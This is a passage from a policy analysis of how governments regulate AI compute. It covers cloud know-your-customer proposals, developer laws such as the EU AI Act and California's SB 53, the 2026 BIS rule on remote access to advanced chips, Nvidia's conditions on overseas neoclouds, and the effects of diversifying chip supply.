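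Congress has considered several ways to close the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud access to controlled chips, which the bureau has not claimed under current law. BIS could then bar providers from serving certain customers, and providers would need a KYC programme to comply. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still "moving through Congress" in July. Meanwhile, in a November 2026 rule, BIS used conditions on chip sales to restrict some remote access.

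The definition of a cloud service will determine how much the Act covers. IAPS points out that the Senate text applies only to customers who rent bare computing capacity. Someone barred from renting it could still train a model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software. IAPS wants the bill to cover these platforms too. The House text seems to go further and include finished software, which could give BIS control over foreigners' access to the AI models themselves.

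A provider that reports a customer to the government may be taking a legal risk. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, a June 2026 announcement from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, says that companies are generally prohibited from giving customer records to the government, and that the bill would let them report suspected misuse. Permission to report helps only if providers examine their customers closely enough to become suspicious. An earlier Gottheimer draft, dated January 2026, would have made know-your-customer (KYC) checks compulsory.

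### Laws for developers

The EU AI Act binds companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they trained them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

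California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish basic information when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

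New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with a similar compute threshold and the same revenue test for large developers. The act gives these developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer described three leading proposals in December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers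 liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

Rules for AI developers can use criteria other than training compute. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would apply to a model that poses significant risks, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would require developers to disclose information about their models, but would exempt fully open-source ones. The user criterion would cover a popular model even if its training compute was below the threshold.

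The US government has also acted against a single developer without using a compute threshold. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut down access to the models in response. IAPS doubts that current law clearly covers people who use a model remotely without receiving a copy. The episode shows that a state can quickly affect a developer within its jurisdiction, even when its legal authority is uncertain.

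The federal measure with the nearest deadlines is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

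The December accord's commitments concern a company's internal safety. They do not control chip sales, although that list includes Nvidia, which also develops AI models. The list leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, so the commitments affect much of that compute only through tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What developer rules need from the hardware

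An official applying the European or Californian threshold needs only a count of the chip's operations. The same formula works for a Google TPU and an Nvidia H100, with a different peak speed for each. About 4,350 seventh-generation TPUs would match the 10,000 H100s in the example, and a developer that used both would add the two results. No vendor has to install a tracking function or hold a cryptographic key. Revenue tests, incident reports and safety audits don't depend on the chip.

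Rules for developers depend on them counting their compute honestly. Biden's 2023 order also told American developers to report their own large training runs, but Heim and colleagues noted that it gave no way to check the figures. The European and Californian rules likewise rely on the developer's own knowledge of its training. A cloud provider's bills would be a good independent check, which is one reason to have rules for both cloud providers and developers.

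The number of operations used to train a model is an incomplete guide to how dangerous it is. It excludes the compute later used to run the model, and two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different abilities. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to development and left large-scale deployment for later work. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could estimate the scale of a deployment from the compute it uses, which reflects how many copies of the model are running and how fast. A regulator could then examine very widely used models more closely if it already had reason to think them risky.

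### Developers that own their compute

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are weakest where the customer and the provider are the same company. Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres. By Epoch AI's estimates, their AI divisions accounted for about 52 per cent of the compute that the five leading American developers used in December 2025. They rented some of that compute, but for most of it no outside company could report a large training run.

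Heim and colleagues classify these firms as compute providers, which gives them a duty to keep records but does not make the records independent. A firm's cloud and AI development businesses both gain from faster progress and lose from an unfavourable report. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the providers themselves. Biden's order instead required owners to report the location and capacity of any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about a month.

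Inspectors can also check a company's declared chip count against sales records. If Nvidia reports selling 200,000 chips to a company that declares 150,000, inspectors can ask about the other 50,000. This works well for Meta's Nvidia chips, but for Google's TPUs, inspectors would need production records from Broadcom or TSMC.

### Work split among several providers

Each provider sees only the compute it supplies, so a developer that uses several could pass a threshold without any one of them noticing. The developer would still have the same legal duty, since the European and Californian laws count all the compute used to train a model, but no single provider's records would be enough to expose a false report.

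Heim and colleagues reply that few providers can supply compute on this scale. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last. If a regulator sets the threshold just above today's models, a developer could hide the next generation only by splitting its training among more than ten large providers, with a considerable loss of efficiency. This argument is strong only for models far above the threshold. It also depends on the number of operators staying small and on training across separate sites remaining difficult.

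Providers could compare records to find customers who use several of them. But providers compete with one another, and sharing details of customers' purchases could break antitrust law. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. An agency could also collect and match the records itself, which would keep commercial secrets from rivals but require technical staff and secure data storage.

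Foreign customers are a further complication. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and they might also strike down a requirement that providers send the US government information about European customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer's government is an ally, providers could report to that government, which would pass on relevant information. The United States, which can compel the providers, would then give up some control in exchange for the ally's cooperation.

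### Providers with a stake in their customers

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. A provider in this position has a financial reason to overlook a customer's breach, because cutting off the customer would reduce the value of its stake in the customer. Google also competes with Anthropic, as does SpaceX, which rents compute to Anthropic. A provider that must watch for large training runs would learn when a rival was preparing a new model.

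Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, and rules to keep the two sufficiently independent. They also raise the possibility of using antitrust law against the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion. A narrower remedy would be to separate the compliance staff, and the records they handle, from the provider's investment and model teams. This would help protect customers' secrets, but it would do less to make the provider willing to report a company it part-owns. To avoid depending on that willingness, the regulator would need evidence the provider doesn't control, such as the developer's own filings.

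Investing in a developer also makes a cloud provider a less credible enforcer. If Amazon paused an Anthropic training run, it would harm a major customer and its own investment. If Google did the same, observers might suspect it of holding back a competitor. A public regulator could reduce both problems by making the decision and giving its reasons, so that the provider only carries out the order.

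### Lobbying and competition policy

When a rule binds five or six very large companies, each has a lot to gain from weakening it and plenty of money to try. Regulators may also come to depend on those companies for technical advice. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency ends up serving the industry it supervises.

The history of the KYC proposal is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. Cloud companies campaigned against the rule, and two years later they still had no binding duty to verify customers. But a change of president removed part of the rule's legal basis, and an independent think tank shared some of the industry's doubts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many comments on an earlier version in 2021 had supported identity checks and record keeping across a broad range of services.

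Regulation can also strengthen the companies it binds, because a large provider can spread the cost of identity checks and monitoring over many more customers than a small one can. Heim and colleagues accept that this could entrench the hyperscalers, but expect the effect to be limited because the duties would apply only to providers capable of frontier-scale work. Open technical standards and shared tools would lower the cost for newcomers. A revenue threshold like California's goes further by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

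Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a company's terms of service can become a form of "private governance" when customers need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, don't know how it makes decisions and cannot effectively challenge them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could enforce safety conditions through their terms of service. If three or four companies did this, a developer they all refused might be unable to train a large model, even if it had broken no law. Heim and colleagues propose appeals for a public licensing system, and decisions that providers make on their own would need the same protection.

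Marciniak regards competition policy as necessary but insufficient, and also calls for interoperable services, public research capacity and enforceable rights of review. Interoperability could ease the conflict between competition policy and compute regulation. If customers can move their work easily, each provider has less power over them, even while the number of providers stays small enough to supervise.

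More competition need not defeat KYC either. Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, to which the Issues in Science and Technology article responds, calls for both competition and KYC. Breaking up a hyperscaler would not change a rule's coverage if the rule still applied to every successor, but a rule that applied only above a certain company size might cover none of them.

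## Using chip sales to bind data centre operators

A government that controls the sale of a chip can set conditions on who may use it afterwards. If the buyer runs a data centre, these conditions can limit which customers it serves, even in a country whose cloud companies the government cannot regulate directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could restrict foreign data centres this way but had not historically done so. BIS began doing so with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

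The rule addresses a gap that BIS had left open. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Wiley judges that the new rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS still licenses movements of chips, but whether a movement needs a licence now depends on who will rent the chips.

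### Who needs a licence

The duty falls on anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, knowing that it will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Norway is included. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. Sellers normally have an exemption for foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that they can't use it here, so an American chip inside a foreign-made server is still covered.

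According to Huxiu's *China's Great AI Migration* (2026), a Chinese essay on the rule and its background, a data centre's refusal or inability to provide information about its customers is a red flag from which BIS can presume the seller knew. Sellers therefore have to ask data centres about their tenants, and data centres have to find out who ultimately owns those tenants. In effect, the United States has imposed a know-your-customer rule on foreign cloud providers before doing so for its own.

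BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption is hard to apply because the same chips can run recommender systems and train large language models. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems for its video apps and also trains large language models. A data centre that relies on the exemption needs to know which kind of work its customer is doing, and it can only partly determine this from usage records.

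The rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is never exported, so it needs no export licence. The Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese companies were probably renting in the United States too, but preferred third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. Closing this route would take a law like the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not yet passed.

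### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can supply a Chinese company with up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. Newer equipment reaches it with far fewer chips. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 Blackwell chips and performs about 360,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2.88 million. Four racks total 11.5 million and a fifth exceeds the limit, which is consistent with Huxiu's figure of four or five racks. As chips improve, it will take fewer racks to reach the same threshold.

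This is a small amount of compute for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would need nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so a similar cluster abroad would be about 2.7 times the limit. ByteDance's lease of 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway is about seven times the limit.

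BIS adds together the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total is 15.8 million and the rule applies, although neither site exceeds the threshold alone. Operators with many sites may find it hard to tell which ones count as linked. Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding sites among the main issues for companies to raise with BIS before public comments close on 19 January 2027.

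### Changes of use and existing services

The rule can apply again after the sale if a data centre changes whom it serves. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the data centre's owner or operator must get a licence for it. This requirement applies even if the chips have since changed hands and the new holder had no part in the original sale.

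Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because this penalty affects future chip purchases, it matters most to operators that want to keep buying. Most of the industry does, since a cloud company that can't buy new chips soon has an outdated product. An operator that has finished expanding has less to lose, though BIS can also put it on the Entity List.

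Chips already in transit on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive without a new licence, if they meet certain conditions.

### Five countries and one exclusion

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five.

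Malaysia's inclusion is unsurprising given how fast its data centre capacity has grown. According to Huxiu, capacity in the state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, rose from 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 900 at the end of 2025, and ByteDance is the largest customer of the Chinese-backed operators there. This shows heavy Chinese demand for renting compute, which was legal, but it is weaker evidence that chips have been leaving Johor for China.

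The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers with an American headquarters or parent, so identical chips in neighbouring buildings can need different permissions. The table shows how the two parts of the rule combine when a vendor ships new chips.

| Owner and location of data centre | Chinese companies' use | Five-country licence | Remote-access licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian, in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
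| American, in Malaysia | None | No, but exporter reports | No |
| American, in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | No, but exporter reports | Yes |
| Norwegian, in Norway | 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Norwegian, in Norway | 500 H100s | No | No |

The exclusion has a practical justification, since the US government can subpoena or fine Microsoft more easily than a Malaysian start-up. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, because they can install new chips in Malaysia while local competitors wait for a decision. If those competitors lose customers as a result, companies that the United States can already regulate directly will own a larger share of the region's compute.

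### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried something similar on a larger scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups: the United States and 18 allies, which faced few limits; arms-embargoed countries such as China, which could get almost nothing; and everyone else. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, each country in the last group had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by making security commitments to the United States. A separate exception covered small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each buyer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

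The operator's nationality mattered in this scheme too. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a "universal" approval for data centre companies from the United States or the 18 allies, which let them build in many countries, subject to limits on where they placed their compute. Companies from elsewhere, apart from the embargoed countries, could apply only for a "national" approval. A British company building in Malaysia could have sought universal approval. Under the 2026 rule, it needs a licence, as a Malaysian company would, because only an American headquarters would exempt it.

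The Diffusion Rule also used chip sales to control cloud services. For certain shipments, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the allied group or rent them over a network to customers outside it. Above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the administration had written the rule without formal consultation and that it would affect far more technology than BIS claimed. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because buyers would move projects to allied countries or the United States, or leave them to American hyperscalers operating abroad. The government never enforced the rule, so the prediction could not be tested. The 2026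 rule drops the national allowances and the controls on model weights, and concentrates on one group of customers. It keeps the preference for American operators, so American hyperscalers may still take over projects in Southeast Asia, as SemiAnalysis predicted for buyers abroad.

### Nvidia's own conditions

Chip vendors can set conditions for operators without waiting for a government. In early November 2026, Nvidia's sales staff began telling overseas cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of the capacity in new contracts must go to customers outside China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) also reports this quota. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reported that the staff gave the instruction only orally. A partner could still have rented 4,900 of every 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies, more than six times the threshold that BIS set two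 weeks later.

Nvidia announced stricter terms on 30 November, shortly before its chief executive was due to appear before Congress. Neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, to verify the chips they hold, so that BIS can audit them. Nvidia also said it would apply the remote-access rule to data centres worldwide that serve restricted countries.

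Accounts differ on what the neoclouds have to verify. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says they must verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products, while Stepansky's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) says they must verify the identity and location of the chips' users. The first account fits the technology better, since Fleet Intelligence cannot identify a logged-in user as a Tencent employee, which only the neocloud's own customer checks could do.

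Nvidia can enforce these terms quickly because a neocloud that loses its supply of Nvidia chips has no comparable replacement. Nvidia also needs no new statute or foreign government's consent. But a neocloud that Nvidia refuses to supply has no obvious right of appeal, and Nvidia can relax the terms when political attention moves elsewhere. The programme also leaves out American neoclouds and chips from AMD and Google. A legal rule can cover every vendor, so that none loses business to a less careful rival.

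### Chinese developers that rent abroad

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies will be able to use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres by the end of 2026, about three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to Huxiu. That is roughly as many as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the institute expects rented compute to make up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2027.

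Early arrangements for training models abroad were clumsy. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers took 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data on a flight to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. Sending the data over the internet might have taken months. Later, engineers logged in from Beijing or Hangzhou, trained a model abroad and brought its weights back to China to run on domestic chips.

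BIS was studying the practice by August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In the weeks before the rule, Moonshot reportedly sought capacity from European neoclouds, which was then legal (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*), and other Chinese companies discussed reserving capacity overseas. The reports of a rush to rent chips abroad came from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*).

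Existing services need a licence too, so leasing early would not have helped much. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing", and that the next versions of Tencent's models would probably be late. Oracle had already cancelled Tencent's five-year lease of roughly 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, worth about $7 billion, after US officials objected. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips in Indonesia that it had wanted for its next model. Alibaba said the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

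How far this sets Chinese AI back depends on what can replace the rented chips. DeepSeek offers some evidence, because it kept its main training in China. Its attempt to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips ran into instability, weak software and slow links between chips, and the model was repeatedly delayed. By 2026, however, DeepSeek had used about 1,000 Huawei chips for the later stages of training V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. These stages usually need much less compute than the initial training, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace a large Nvidia cluster.

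Domestic chips also have to serve a fast-growing number of users. Huxiu reports that demand for ByteDance's Doubao assistant, which has more than 200 million daily users, is taking capacity away from training. Developers of open models can also serve foreign users by letting other companies run the models. Moonshot has been arranging for American cloud companies to host K3 on their own chips and share the revenue.

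### Disputes over law, cost and enforcement

BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The legal argument most likely to matter to operators concerns earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion thought those services were lawful. If BIS now takes a different view, they could face penalties for contracts they signed years ago.

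According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business in just over two weeks. Nvidia reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Some of these deals may go ahead once BIS grants licences. Until then, the delay also affects data centres in the region that have no Chinese customers.

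Enforcement is more doubtful. BIS has to judge corporate ownership and rental contracts in dozens of countries, and foreign companies hold most of the evidence. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, may also lack enthusiasm for the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Commerce will now decide the licence applications.

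The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that reopening H200 sales to China while Congress pushed to restrict remote access sent mixed signals about US aims. Nvidia has since said it is no longer shipping H200s to China.

The rule depends heavily on the governments of the countries where the data centres are. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. Singapore's ministries replied that they "do not condone" companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls and were consulting affected businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). China called the rule "economic coercion".

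### Many operators, but only controlled chips

A licensing condition on chip sales applies to every operator that buys the chips, however many there are. A neocloud founded next month in Kazakhstan would come under the remote-access rule when it first ordered Nvidia chips, without BIS having to add it to a list or negotiate with its government. A rule that named only the five hyperscalers would miss it. But BIS has more checking to do as the number of operators grows, because each has its own tenants, paperwork and reasons to be careless.

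The condition depends on who rents the chips, not on what they do with them. An operator needs a remote-access licence to rent 3,000 H100s to a careful Chinese developer, but not to a reckless developer in France.

The firmest limit on this approach is that it works only for chips under American jurisdiction. These include AMD's chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's, so an operator cannot escape the conditions by switching between American suppliers. But the United States cannot attach conditions to the sale of Huawei's chips. Lau expects all Chinese AI companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. If those chips become good enough to export in quantity, a data centre in Johor could rent them to Tencent without approval from the US government or Nvidia.

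## If chip supply diversifies while a few operators keep most compute

New competition for Nvidia would affect American controls differently depending on where the competing chips come from. Google and Amazon design chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in the same factories as Nvidia's. Other designers might turn to Samsung or Intel. Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories, which are the hardest for Washington to influence. Some new hardware also works so differently from Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) that the thresholds in the export rules fit it poorly.

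| What diversifies | Vendor levers that survive | Vendor levers that weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Designers that share TSMC | Export licences; controls on foundries, memory and lithography | Tracking and customer checks that depend on Nvidia alone |
| Foundries in allied states | Export licences; the foreign direct product rule; controls on lithography | Pressure on TSMC alone |
| A Chinese supply chain | Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, which act slowly | Licences for finished chips, and any conditions attached to them |
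| Hardware unlike a GPU | Controls on foundries and on named buyers | Thresholds based on arithmetic speed |

Suppose that the hyperscalers meanwhile keep about the same share of the world's AI compute as they had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts that share at 71 per cent.

### Why large operators design their own chips

A company pays most of the cost of designing a chip once, however many it makes. It then saves money on every chip it would otherwise have bought. If F is the fixed cost of the design and its software, and s is the saving per unit of computing power, the company breaks even at:

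N = F / s

At Epoch AI's estimated prices, a seventh-generation TPU costs about $12,000 less per H100-equivalent (H100e) than an Nvidia B300. Assume, for illustration, that the design and software cost $2 billion:

2,000,000,000 / 12,000 ≈ 167,000 H100e

If developing a custom chip costs $2 billion and saves $12,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e) compared with buying from Nvidia, an operator breaks even at about 167,000 H100e. Google's TPUs add up to almost 4 million H100e, about 24 times that figure. A neocloud that needs 20,000 H100e would save $240 million and lose the remaining $1.76 billion. The break-even point is higher if the new chip runs less efficiently than Nvidia's or arrives late.

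Large operators have other reasons. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes TPUs and Trainium as a way for AI developers to secure supply and control costs, and custom chips as a source of future bargaining power. A hyperscaler also knows its workloads years ahead and can commit to using the chips its team designs.

Few companies without a hyperscaler's scale could attempt to design their own chips, so concentration among operators helps to cause diversity among chip designers, and a regulator should expect the two to appear together. But scale alone isn't enough to move an operator mostly onto its own chips. Of the five hyperscalers, only Google had more of its own chips than Nvidia's at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

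### Google's chips reach outside customers

In April 2026 Google said it would sell TPU hardware to a small group of customers for use in their own data centres (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google's TPU chips alongside Nvidia*). Neoclouds such as Fluidstack already ran TPUs. Parekh reports that Oracle will buy eighth-generation TPUs, in separate versions for training and inference, and rent them out from 2027. Neither Google nor Oracle has disclosed how many TPUs Oracle will buy (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*).

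The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relied on one unnamed person and gave no price or quantity, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI has, however, advertised for an engineer to lead the work of adapting its models to TPUs. But it rented TPUs in 2025 and soon afterwards said it had no active plans to use them, so this plan could lapse too.

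Anthropic has committed far more. Its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom. It also lists $114.5 billion of spending with Google Cloud, but doesn't specify how much of that is for TPUs. Anthropic estimates in the filing that it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU compute from 2028 to 2031. Parekh adds these up to roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's compute commitments. But only the Broadcom leases, about a fifth of those commitments, are both firm and certain to be for TPUs.

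Contracts measured in gigawatts show the same shift. Air Street Press counted these in July 2026.

| Developer | Nvidia | Other designers | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 GW | 16 GW (Broadcom 10, AMD 6) | 38% |
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 17% |

Many of these chips don't exist yet. OpenAI unveiled its Broadcom chip in June and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Anthropic's figure for other designers is probably too low, because Anthropic has disclosed only part of its TPU and Trainium capacity in gigawatts. Nvidia also remains OpenAI's largest supplier by a wide margin in dollar terms. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August that OpenAI had committed roughly $600 billion to Nvidia servers through 2030.

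Software has been one of the main obstacles to leaving Nvidia. By some accounts, developers build more than 85 per cent of AI applications with PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that Meta originally designed around Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, which lets developers run existing PyTorch programs on TPUs after changing a few settings, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*. Amazon announced TorchNeuron, a similar product for Trainium, the same week. It also contributed code that makes several PyTorch features less dependent on Nvidia.

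Researchers outside the largest companies have barely moved away from Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 per cent of the AI chips mentioned in research papers in 2026, and mentions of TPUs fell by 7 per cent. Papers are a poor guide to what closed laboratories use, but these figures suggest that, so far, mostly a few very large buyers have diversified.

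### More designers and more allied foundries

American export licensing can cover Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's H100s. Google exports a TPU when it ships one to its own data centre abroad, so the rules can apply even without a sale. The government could also still hold up Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips together by acting on TSMC or the memory makers. A new chip design adds little to total supply while those companies are short of capacity. Constantin reports that Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs because customers had taken so much of the supply.

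Measures that depend on one chip designer lose more of their effect when supply diversifies. If only Nvidia built location checks into its chips, the checks would cover 38 per cent of the gigawatts OpenAI has contracted for. AMD and Broadcom would have to add their own to cover the rest. Nvidia's private conditions on neoclouds also lose force once a neocloud can buy TPUs and move its software to them cheaply.

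Broadcom may gain influence as Nvidia loses it. It helps design both Google's TPU and OpenAI's chip, and it leases TPU systems to Anthropic. All three AI companies could therefore reduce their dependence on Nvidia but come to depend on Broadcom. Because Broadcom is American, the US government would have a new firm to supervise but would not lose jurisdiction.

More foundries would make little difference to American legal authority if they were in allied countries. If TSMC's share of advanced production fell to 50 per cent and Samsung and Intel each took 25, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would drop from more than 8,100 to 3,750, but an agency would still have only three firms to supervise. Intel is American, and Samsung depends on American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covers both. All three firms also need ASML's machines. Taiwan would lose influence to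 South Korea and the United States, and an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would do less damage.

The November 2026 export rule shows that this authority already works on more than one foundry. Under the rule, a foundry can no longer clear a Chinese company's chip just by confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, cites market reports that TSMC had suspended affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. Samsung reportedly told some Chinese customers that it would pause supply of chips awaiting review. TSMC had not answered the newspaper's questions.

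The rule is also imprecise. Phones, cars and optical networks use 16-nanometre chips, which foundries have produced commercially for more than a decade. A designer can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify a chip as uncontrolled, but has to wait for the answer.

### Chinese chip production

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power. That share rises to only 6 per cent at the ends of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei.

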